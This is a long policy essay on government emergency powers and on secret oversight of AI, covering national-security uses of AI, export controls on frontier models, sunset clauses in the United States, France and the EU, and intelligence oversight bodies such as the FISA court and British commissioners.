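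These examples show that small models can be dangerous, but they don't show that large ones are safe. The dispute over Mythos 5 arose because it was a very capable general model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Computing power remains a useful early warning for models of that kind. The thresholds will also need to change as chips improve, so changing them is not in itself evidence of a commercial motive.

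The argument that export controls serve purposes other than security is strongest for the H200, because the government raised the limit on what China could buy and charged for the extra access. Gupta and Reddie would tie controls to tests of what a system can do. But their definition of weaponisation includes any system able to create "an asymmetric advantage in conflict", so officials would still have plenty to bargain over.

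### The case for speed and flexibility

The government's best defence of its export powers is that published rules are slow and let rivals see what to buy before the rules take effect. A letter can stop a shipment within hours and affects one company instead of a whole industry. If somebody really had found a way to turn a public model into a cyber weapon, a two-month comment period would have been far too long. Kessler also told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

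Members of both parties were unconvinced. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

Commerce never published its evidence, even after Anthropic had blocked the method and disclosure would have helped attackers much less. Urgency can excuse sending a letter without reasons on the evening of 12 June, but it does not explain withholding the evidence afterwards. Commerce could also have followed the letter with a temporary public rule. Mayer Brown points out that the control list already has a holding category for new items, where BIS could describe the technical features that concern it. Anthropic's competitors would then have known which abilities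 in their own models might make a licence necessary.

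## Whether emergency powers end

The Commerce Department could have replaced its letter to Anthropic with a temporary rule, but temporary security powers often last much longer than governments promise. The United States has had a law intended to prevent this, the National Emergencies Act, since 1976.

### What Congress wanted in 1976

In the early 1970s a Senate committee began studying how to end a state of emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950 against "communist imperialism". It found that three others were still in force, over the banking crisis of 1933, a postal strike in 1970, and currency and trade problems in 1971. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) explains that the Act ended these emergencies and gave Congress a way to review new ones.

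Congress tried to make emergencies easier to end, as LegBranch's *The National Emergencies Act of 1976* explains, but it did not define an emergency. A president who declares one must publish the declaration and name the statutes he intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless he publishes a notice continuing it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026).

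Congress could originally end an emergency sooner by a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. A committee has 15 days to report on such a resolution, and a floor vote should follow within three more days. The Act, reprinted in the House Manual's *Statutory Legislative Procedures*, also requires that every six months each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that members were forcing themselves to face the question, and would have to take the blame as well as the glory.

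The Supreme Court removed the most important part of this design in 1983, when it held in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress cannot overrule the executive by a resolution that never goes to the president (a "legislative veto"). Congress therefore amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. As the Niskanen Center points out, ending an emergency against the president's wishes now required two-thirds of both chambers instead of a simple majority.

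Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the amendment, thought Congress would lose little in practice, because a disagreement with the president would end in an impasse either way. But an impasse now leaves the emergency in force, whereas a majority vote would have ended it under the old rule.

### Fifty years of renewals

Congress has mostly ignored the six-monthly review. In 1980 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by Frank Church, who had helped design the Act, reviewed the Iran emergency twice. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another attempt until 2005. Both chambers now treat the provision as allowing a vote every six months, not requiring one.

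By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. It ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to end it.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026, about half of which were still in force. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number in force at 48, although the total depends on whether one counts related orders separately. The oldest, over the hostage crisis in Iran, dates from 14 November 1979, and ten of those in force in June began in 2001 or earlier. In September 2026 President Trump renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of September 2001, for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026).

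Presidents do end some emergencies, usually when their policy towards a country changes. President George H. W. Bush ended the one over South Africa in 1991, and Biden ended the one over Zimbabwe in 2024. A few have lapsed because nobody renewed them, including those declared over swine flu in 2009 and over foreign equipment in the electricity grid in 2020. The White House declared a new emergency over grid equipment in August 2026, in *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026).

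Congress is willing to let some of these emergencies continue. In July 2023 the House voted on resolutions to end five of them, over Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria, and none received more than 30 votes in favor. Most long-running emergencies provide the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments, officials or armed groups, and many legislators are content with those sanctions. But legislators who want permanent sanctions could enact them in an ordinary statute. Under the yearly notice, they don't have to decide what the sanctions should cover or when they should stop.

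Several of the emergencies affect AI. One, declared in 2015 over foreign hacking, provided legal authority for part of Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later revoked. Another, declared in 2023, is the basis for restrictions on American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI and other sensitive technologies.

An expiry date can itself lead to an emergency declaration. Congress used to put an end date on its main export control statute, and when the statute lapsed without a replacement, presidents declared an emergency to keep the regulations in force. The Brennan Center lists six such declarations between 1983 and 2001. The export control system rested on the last of them until Congress passed the permanent Export Control Reform Act in 2018, and Trump still renewed that emergency in August 2025.

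### The border wall

On 15 February 2019 Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border so that he could spend military construction money on a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41 to do the same. Trump vetoed the resolution on 15 March. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the two-thirds required.

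Congress tried again six months later. The Senate passed a resolution 54 to 41 and the House passed it 236 to 174, but Trump vetoed it in October, and the Senate's override vote also failed, 53 to 36. Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office in January 2021, and Trump declared a new one on his first day back in 2025.

Under the law as Congress wrote it in 1976, the Senate's vote on 14 March 2019 would have ended the emergency after four weeks. Ackerman's scheme requires the government to win votes to continue an emergency, and the 41 senators who supported Trump would have been too few even for the first approval. Whether an emergency ends can therefore depend on which side needs the votes, even if no legislator changes their mind.

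The House majority can also prevent a vote. In February 2019 it switched off the Act's fast procedure for any later resolution on the border emergency, although it was about to pass one. In 2021 a Democratic majority did the same to protect Biden's COVID-19 emergency. In 2025 Republican leaders used a similar rule to block a vote on Trump's emergency over drugs from Canada. After the rule expired in February 2026 and three Republicans helped defeat a replacement, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* called the vote a symbolic victory, because Trump would almost certainly veto the resolution if it reached him.

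### The 2026 ruling on tariffs

Nine days after that vote, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Congress had been unable to end. Trump had imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president who has declared an emergency respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. He declared one emergency over illegal drugs and another over trade deficits, then taxed most goods from Canada and Mexico at 25 percent and imports from almost everywhere at 10 percent or more. For a time, the combined rate on most Chinese goods was 145 percent.

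In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the Supreme Court's nine justices held that the 1977 Act does not authorise tariffs. The constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and the government admitted that the president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. The Act lets him "regulate" imports, and its eight other verbs include "block" and "prohibit", but it never mentions tariffs or duties. No earlier president had used it to impose them. The justices added that if "regulate" included taxing, the Act would also allow taxes on exports, which the constitution forbids.

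Chief Justice John Roberts and two others in the majority also relied on the principle that Congress speaks clearly when it hands over a power of great economic and political importance. They saw no reason to relax it for emergency laws, since many emergencies under the Act were still running, including the one over Iran. They also noted that, on the government's reading, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the president. The other three in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

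The Court did not decide whether drugs or trade deficits were real emergencies, a question the government had argued no court could decide. The ruling limited what an emergency allows but did not end the emergencies. Trump ended the tariffs the day of the ruling, but a month later he renewed the emergency over trade deficits for another year.

Some reformers want emergencies to end unless Congress approves them. A June 2026 draft of the *Article One Act* from Rep. Roy's office would require both a presidential order and an act of Congress for each renewal. In November the law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver proposed short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

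### The French state of emergency

Under a 1955 law passed during the Algerian War, the French government can declare a state of emergency for 12 days, and only parliament can extend it. President François Hollande declared one on the night of 13 November 2015, during the attacks that killed 130 people in and around Paris.

France's parliament extended the state of emergency six times, the first time almost unanimously. On 14 July 2016 President Hollande said that he would let it end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency by six months. It ended on 1 November 2017, after nearly two years.

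It let prefects, who represent the central government locally, order house searches, and it let the interior minister confine people to their homes, both without a judge's permission. The police carried out more than 4,000 searches, most of them in the first few months. By late 2016 these had led to about 20 investigations into involvement in a terrorist plot, several dozen into the offence of glorifying terrorism, and many others into drugs or illegal weapons.

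The small number of prosecutions does not prove that the searches were useless, because the police also wanted intelligence and hoped to disrupt plots early. But the benefits faded quickly. In January 2016 Jean-Jacques Urvoas, who led the National Assembly's monitoring of the emergency, said that it had already achieved most of what it could. Parliament then extended the emergency five more times. The government also used the powers for other purposes, confining about two dozen climate activists to their homes during the 2015 Paris climate summit.

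Two days before the emergency ended, President Emmanuel Macron signed a law that put milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. Prefects could now set up security zones around events and close places of worship that promoted terrorism. They could also have homes searched, but only with a judge's permission. The interior minister could forbid a suspect to leave his town. These four powers were due to expire on 31 December 2020, but Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent.

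A 2015 French law let the intelligence services run automated analysis on communications records to detect terrorist threats, as a trial until the end of 2018. Parliament extended the trial twice and made the power permanent in 2021.

### A sunset clause that worked

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, let investigators obtain business records. Congress gave the section an end date and renewed it several times. In June 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls.

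The next expiry date was 1 June 2015. The Senate's Republican leaders tried to extend the section unchanged but could not get the votes, and it lapsed. On 2 June Congress passed a replacement that ended the bulk collection but still let the NSA ask phone companies for the records connected with a particular number. The NSA stopped using this narrower power in 2019, and the section lapsed again in March 2020, when Congress and Trump could not agree on a renewal.

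Several conditions made the difference in 2015:

- Supporters of the programme needed a new law to keep it. Opponents only had to withhold their votes, and had no veto to overcome.
- The public knew what the power was for. During the earlier renewals it had not, and the same kind of deadline had achieved little.
- People with access to the secrets had examined the results. A federal privacy board reported in 2014 that it could not find one counter-terrorism investigation whose outcome the programme had clearly changed.
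- A federal appeals court had ruled three weeks earlier that section 215 did not authorise the programme at all.
- Legislators had a narrower substitute ready, so they could end bulk collection without appearing to leave the country undefended.

One drawback of the lapses was that they also removed less controversial tools, such as wiretap orders that follow a suspect from one phone to another, except in investigations that had already begun. Congress has renewed other surveillance powers when they were due to expire, including the one that covers foreigners' messages held by American companies, which it extended in 2012, 2018 and 2024. A sunset clause gives opponents a chance to block renewal, but they still need evidence and allies to succeed.

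### End dates in AI law

Whether an emergency power has an end date matters less than what happens if nobody acts by that date and how hard the power is to renew.

| Power or exemption | If nobody acts | Who can keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| US national emergency | Ends after a year | The president, by publishing a notice |
| French state of emergency | Ends on the date parliament last set | Parliament, by an ordinary majority |
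| Section 215 | Ended on a fixed date | Congress and the president, by a new law |
| EU AI Act, Article 46 permission | Ends with the safety assessment | Nobody, although a slow assessment prolongs it |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 authorisation for live facial recognition | Ends at the limit set for that search | A court or independent authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Continues | Nobody needs to |
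| Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 4(2) | Continues | Nobody needs to |

The two EU derogations do well at ensuring that individual permissions end, but the national laws that allow live facial recognition can stay in force indefinitely. In California, the only time limit on a redaction makes investigation harder, because after five years a developer may discard the full text of its safety document and leave the redacted version unchanged.

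When a derogation ends, the duty it suspended applies again. Article 2(3) is instead a scope exclusion, so intelligence services never had a duty to test or document their systems, and there is no suspended duty to restore. Imposing one would require amending the Act. The Commission would have to propose the amendment, and the Parliament and a large majority of the governments that asked for the exclusion would have to accept it.

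Legislators could still set an end date for an exclusion, after which the law would apply to security agencies for the first time. They would need to give the agencies time to prepare, and they might postpone the date, as the EU did in 2026 with its requirements for high-risk systems. But the agencies would at least have to explain why they needed longer.

A scheduled review is a weaker alternative. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to report on how the whole law is working by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission could examine the national-security exclusion in Article 2(3), but the exclusion would continue whatever the Commission found. The Commission would also have little evidence about how the exclusion is used, because agencies do not have to report the systems they exclude.

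### Permanent threats

Defenders of long-lasting powers can reply that some dangers do not end. Ammirato thought this about the Ottoman Empire, and it is true of terrorism and of the rivalry over advanced chips. Renewing emergency powers over such a danger soon becomes a formality. Passing a permanent law may be more honest, because legislators have to admit that they want the power permanently.

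The French law of 2017 partly supports this reply. Under the state of emergency, police needed only a prefect's order to search a home, while the permanent law also requires a judge's permission. Parliament could accept rules for normal times that it would not have accepted in November 2015. The export statute of 2018 also improved on seventeen years of emergency orders, since Congress at least stated the controls' purpose.

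But a permanent law also deprives opponents of a scheduled chance to demand evidence. Without a deadline in 2015, the collection of phone records might have survived Snowden's revelations, because its supporters could have refused to hold a vote. Legislators could reduce this risk by making most rules permanent and putting an end date only on the most intrusive powers, such as searching the records of people who are not suspects.

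The reply is a poor defence of Article 2(3). The article is permanent, but it contains no rules for security agencies and does not require any government to write them.

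## Whether secret uses can be overseen

A security agency exempt from an AI safety law may still have internal rules, but governments often leave those rules unpublished. Only people with security clearance can then check whether the agency follows them. The United States set up a system of such overseers in the late 1970s, after a Senate committee found that its intelligence agencies had committed abuses without one.

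### From the Church Committee to a secret court

In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The Senate responded by setting up a committee, chaired by Frank Church, to investigate. The committee interviewed about 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents before it published its final report in April 1976.

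The committee found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters over twenty years, and that three telegraph companies had given the NSA copies of international telegrams for thirty years. The FBI had tried to break up lawful political groups and had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. William Sullivan, who had run the FBI's domestic intelligence work, testified that he never heard a colleague ask whether any of this was legal. Congress rarely asked either, since oversight was left to a handful of senior members, some of whom preferred not to know the details.

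Both chambers of Congress then created permanent intelligence committees. In 1978 Congress also set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges must approve most wiretaps on suspected foreign agents in the United States. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side.

Between 1979 and 2012 the US government made about 34,000 applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which refused about a dozen. The number of refusals, which critics took as proof that the court was a rubber stamp, leaves out applications that the government rewrote or withdrew after judges raised doubts. Judge Reggie Walton, the court's presiding judge at the time, reported that its questions had led to substantive changes in 24 percent of the matters it received in the summer of 2013. Judges also approve nearly all applications for ordinary police wiretaps.

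A more serious problem is that approval figures cannot show whether the government told the court the truth. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four. The inspector general then sampled 29 other applications and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all 25 for which the FBI could produce a supporting file. The department later concluded that almost none of these were material. But the judges could not have known whether they were, because they had seen only the applications and not the files.

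### The 2013 disclosures and the reforms

The court first approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2006. Its first opinion explaining why the law allowed this came in August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden revealed the programme.

The court had already learned from the Justice Department, in January 2009, that the NSA was breaking its rules. Analysts could search the records only for phone numbers with a reasonable link to terrorism, but an automated system compared each day's new records with a list of almost 18,000 numbers. Fewer than 2,000 of them met that standard. The NSA explained that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. Judge Walton then made the agency seek approval for each search, a restriction that lasted several months. A cleared judge had imposed a real penalty, but only after the government reported its own violation, and the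 public did not learn of it for four years.

Members of the intelligence committees also knew about the programme. At an open hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not knowingly. Wyden knew the answer was wrong but could not say why without disclosing classified information.

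Snowden's documents also made it possible to sue. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their communications. After the leak, the American Civil Liberties Union could show that its phone company was giving the government its records, and it won the 2015 appeal that helped end bulk collection.

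The 2015 reform law also gave the court a panel of cleared outside lawyers who can argue against the government in new or significant cases, and required the government to publish the court's important opinions as far as secrecy allows. The NSA's director appointed Anne Neuberger as chief risk officer. She writes in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026) that the agency faced a loss of public trust as well as a disagreement over policy. By her standard, an informed citizen should be able to read what is public and believe that secret operations respect the constitution.

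The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had found little benefit from the phone records programme, has since lost most of its capacity. It is an independent agency with five seats, and one party can hold at most three. In 2024 it held a public forum on AI in counter-terrorism. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving one member, too few for the board to open new investigations or issue reports in its own name. Walton, sitting as an ordinary federal judge, ruled that May that two of the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended his order while the government appealed.

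### British commissioners and the tribunal

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires two approvals for the most intrusive surveillance. A minister signs the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect. In urgent cases the warrant can take effect first, and the commissioner must decide within three working days. The commissioners' office also inspects the agencies' records and systems, while the American surveillance court has no comparable staff for inspections.

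Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without first proving that it happened. In February 2015 the tribunal held that GCHQ's access to data from the NSA had been unlawful until the previous December, because the rules governing it had been secret. The case arose from Snowden's disclosures, and the ruling was the tribunal's first against an intelligence agency since its creation fifteen years earlier.

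The British system has also failed, like the American court. In 2019 the head of the commissioners' office found that MI5, the domestic security service, had been storing intercepted data unlawfully. Commissioners had approved warrants believing that MI5 was following the rules on storage and deletion. In 2023 the tribunal found serious failings at senior levels of MI5 going back to 2014. Requiring approval from both a minister and a judge gave little extra protection because both relied on MI5's assurances.

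### The 2024 framework for security uses of AI

President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, with a separate framework that listed what agencies could not do and what they had to check. The framework was public, but most of the uses it governed were secret.

It prohibited some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They could not remove human control from the steps that inform and carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It allowed other uses only under certain conditions. For example, an agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but only with rigorous testing and trained people overseeing it.

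Another category, high-impact uses, covered systems whose output was a main basis for a decision with serious consequences, such as using biometric data to identify someone for military action. Agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, have people outside the development team review it, and train its operators. They also had to send the White House a yearly inventory of these uses. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard that would seriously impede critical operations, but had to give written reasons and report the waiver. All this reporting stayed inside the executive branch, so the framework depended on the president's continued support.

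In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the framework was guidance issued under the 2024 memorandum, so it was almost certainly rescinded too. Before President Trump's return to office, the Institute for Law & AI thought parts of the 2024 memorandum might survive, because national security policy often carries over between administrations.

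NSPM-11 ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September, along with a classified annex. It is unclear whether either is complete. The new policy should resemble the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate", which leaves wide discretion. The memorandum requires testing and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. It also bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this adds little because such surveillance is already forbidden. The 2024 framework named particular uses, which gave inspectors something more definite to look for. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Washington privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's assurances about rights lip service.

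### The review of autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense has had a public policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version in the public record, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not ban autonomous weapons.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. At the first review, they check that the design limits attacks in time and area and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that a testing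 plan and a preliminary legal review are in place. At the second, they check that tests under realistic conditions have confirmed that the design works.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, including weapons that attack only targets an operator has chosen and supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or non-weapon systems at all. A program that only recommends targets to an officer is therefore probably outside it, although a mistaken recommendation can also kill people.

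One of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need, set an end date for the waiver or require written reasons. The separate duties to test the weapon and check its legality still apply.

Congress has added requirements to notify people outside the department, which the directive lacks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the secretary must tell the defence committees about any waiver, explain any change to the directive within 30 days, and report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. These requirements are in statutes, so a president cannot cancel them by memorandum.

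Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. According to Breaking Defense, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review, and it was unclear in 2023 whether any had since. NSPM-11 also gave the department 90 days to rewrite the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether that was enough time to analyse the risk to American troops, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate committee's proposal to write the requirement of human judgement into law, which would stop the department from dropping it in a later revision.

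### The unpublished framework for frontier models

The government has gone further with secrecy in its review of new commercial models. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing, and it does not require reports to Congress.

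Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would learn the details. Axios later reported that the White House did not let even these companies scan or photograph the final text at a meeting in early August, so they had to rely on memory. The framework was still secret in October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed who had access to it among the things outsiders did not know.

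Most of what is known comes from leaks. According to Axios, the framework does not clearly define a national-security risk, and it excludes open models, which anyone can download. Several officials take part in a review, rather than a single responsible office. Models under review must stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. These precautions are a sensible way to protect developers' secrets from theft, but they do not help anyone check the government's decisions.

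De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may review dangerous models before release. She asks what makes a model covered, what happens when the 30 days run out, how the government picks the organisations that get early access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will be told. She points out that the government has long published the technical thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods secret. The same division would work here. The government could publish the number of reviews and their outcomes without helping developers train models to pass, and keep secret the test questions, which might help them do so.

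Secrecy matters more because the export letter to Anthropic pressured companies to take part. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. The think tank opposes Trump and offers no evidence that this has happened, but nobody outside the process could currently rule it out. A coalition of more than two dozen groups from the left and right has asked for the framework's text, according to Gold (2026), *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

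| Rule | Who can relax it | Who outside the agency hears of it | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework (rescinded) | The agency's chief AI officer | The White House | Yes |
| NSPM-11's order to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies | The agency head, for up to a year | Two White House advisers, within 30 days | Yes, apart from the classified annex |
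| Directive 3000.09 | The deputy secretary of defense | Congress, by statute | Yes, in the 2023 version |
| Framework under Order 14409 | Unknown | Unknown | No |

### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who advised the Biden White House on national security law, thinks AI makes the usual problems of secrecy much worse. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), she calls national security work a black box because outsiders cannot see what agencies decide or why. She calls an AI model a second black box because even its users often cannot explain how it reached a result.

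Democracies normally oversee secret activities by letting a few people with security clearances stand in for the public and ask officials what they did, on what evidence and under which law. Deeks argues that this fails when an official acted on a model's output and cannot explain what produced it. The overseer and even the agency may then be unable to tell whether the decision was lawful or competent. She wants Congress to pass a statute for high-risk uses, modelled on the covert action law, which requires the president to approve an operation and notify the intelligence committees.

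Inspectors and committees with security clearance can examine uses of AI that are kept secret from the public. They can learn a lot without understanding a model's inner workings. An inspector can run a facial recognition system on photographs of known people and count its mistakes, or check the logs to see how often analysts rejected its suggestions. These checks address much of the worry about opaque models, as long as the agency keeps the logs and lets the inspector use the system.

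The NSA's phone records programme provides evidence for both sides. Nobody at the agency understood the whole system, as Deeks would expect, even though the alert list was far simpler than a modern AI model. But once a judge knew the facts, he could restrict the programme without a technical explanation of every part.

The reply is weaker if agencies do not tell the overseers what exists. In August 2026 Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, and four colleagues asked how the administration judged a model's national-security risk (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Warner apparently had to ask in a public letter even though few people in Congress have better access to secrets.

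Deeks also considers technology companies as a possible check on government. NSPM-11 limits their ability to act as one by directing agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable a system or materially change it without the government's approval. Neuberger, like Thayer, thinks companies should not set their own limits on lawful uses, but she wants developers to advise the military on how models fail, such as when they shift their answers to please the user.

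### What made overseers effective

Overseers have done best when they could read an agency's own files. Unlike the judges, the inspector general who examined the Page applications could compare each claim with the evidence behind it. For AI, the equivalent would be test results, records of use and access to the model. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence bill before Congress would give legislators the results of AI safety tests and require reports on incidents involving autonomous weapons.

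Overseers need staff whom the agency does not control to read its files. Between 2009 and 2014, the Senate intelligence committee's staff examined more than six million pages on the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. They concluded that the CIA had misled the White House and Congress about how well its brutal methods worked, a finding the agency partly disputed. During the investigation, CIA employees improperly searched computers the committee was using, and the agency's director had to apologise.

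Independence also depends on who can dismiss the overseer. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Pentagon, without giving Congress the notice and reasons the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. The inspectors who remain may now be more reluctant to criticise a programme the president favours.

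Legislators have a stronger tool in their control of the budget. In 2003 Congress cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal data. Congress did not need to prove that the programme was illegal. But some of the research continued at other agencies under different names, with money from the secret part of the budget, so the public did not know how much had ended.

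Many of the best-known investigations began with a leak or a press report. A 1974 *New York Times* article led to the Church Committee, and Snowden's documents led to the 2015 reforms. The cleared overseers had known about the collection of phone records for years, but public pressure gave them a reason to act and the freedom to talk about it. Leaks can also do serious damage, and Snowden took many documents that had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Leaks may also be less useful for overseeing AI. A leaked memo can show that an agency uses a model, but not how often the model is wrong, unless someone inside the agency has measured it.
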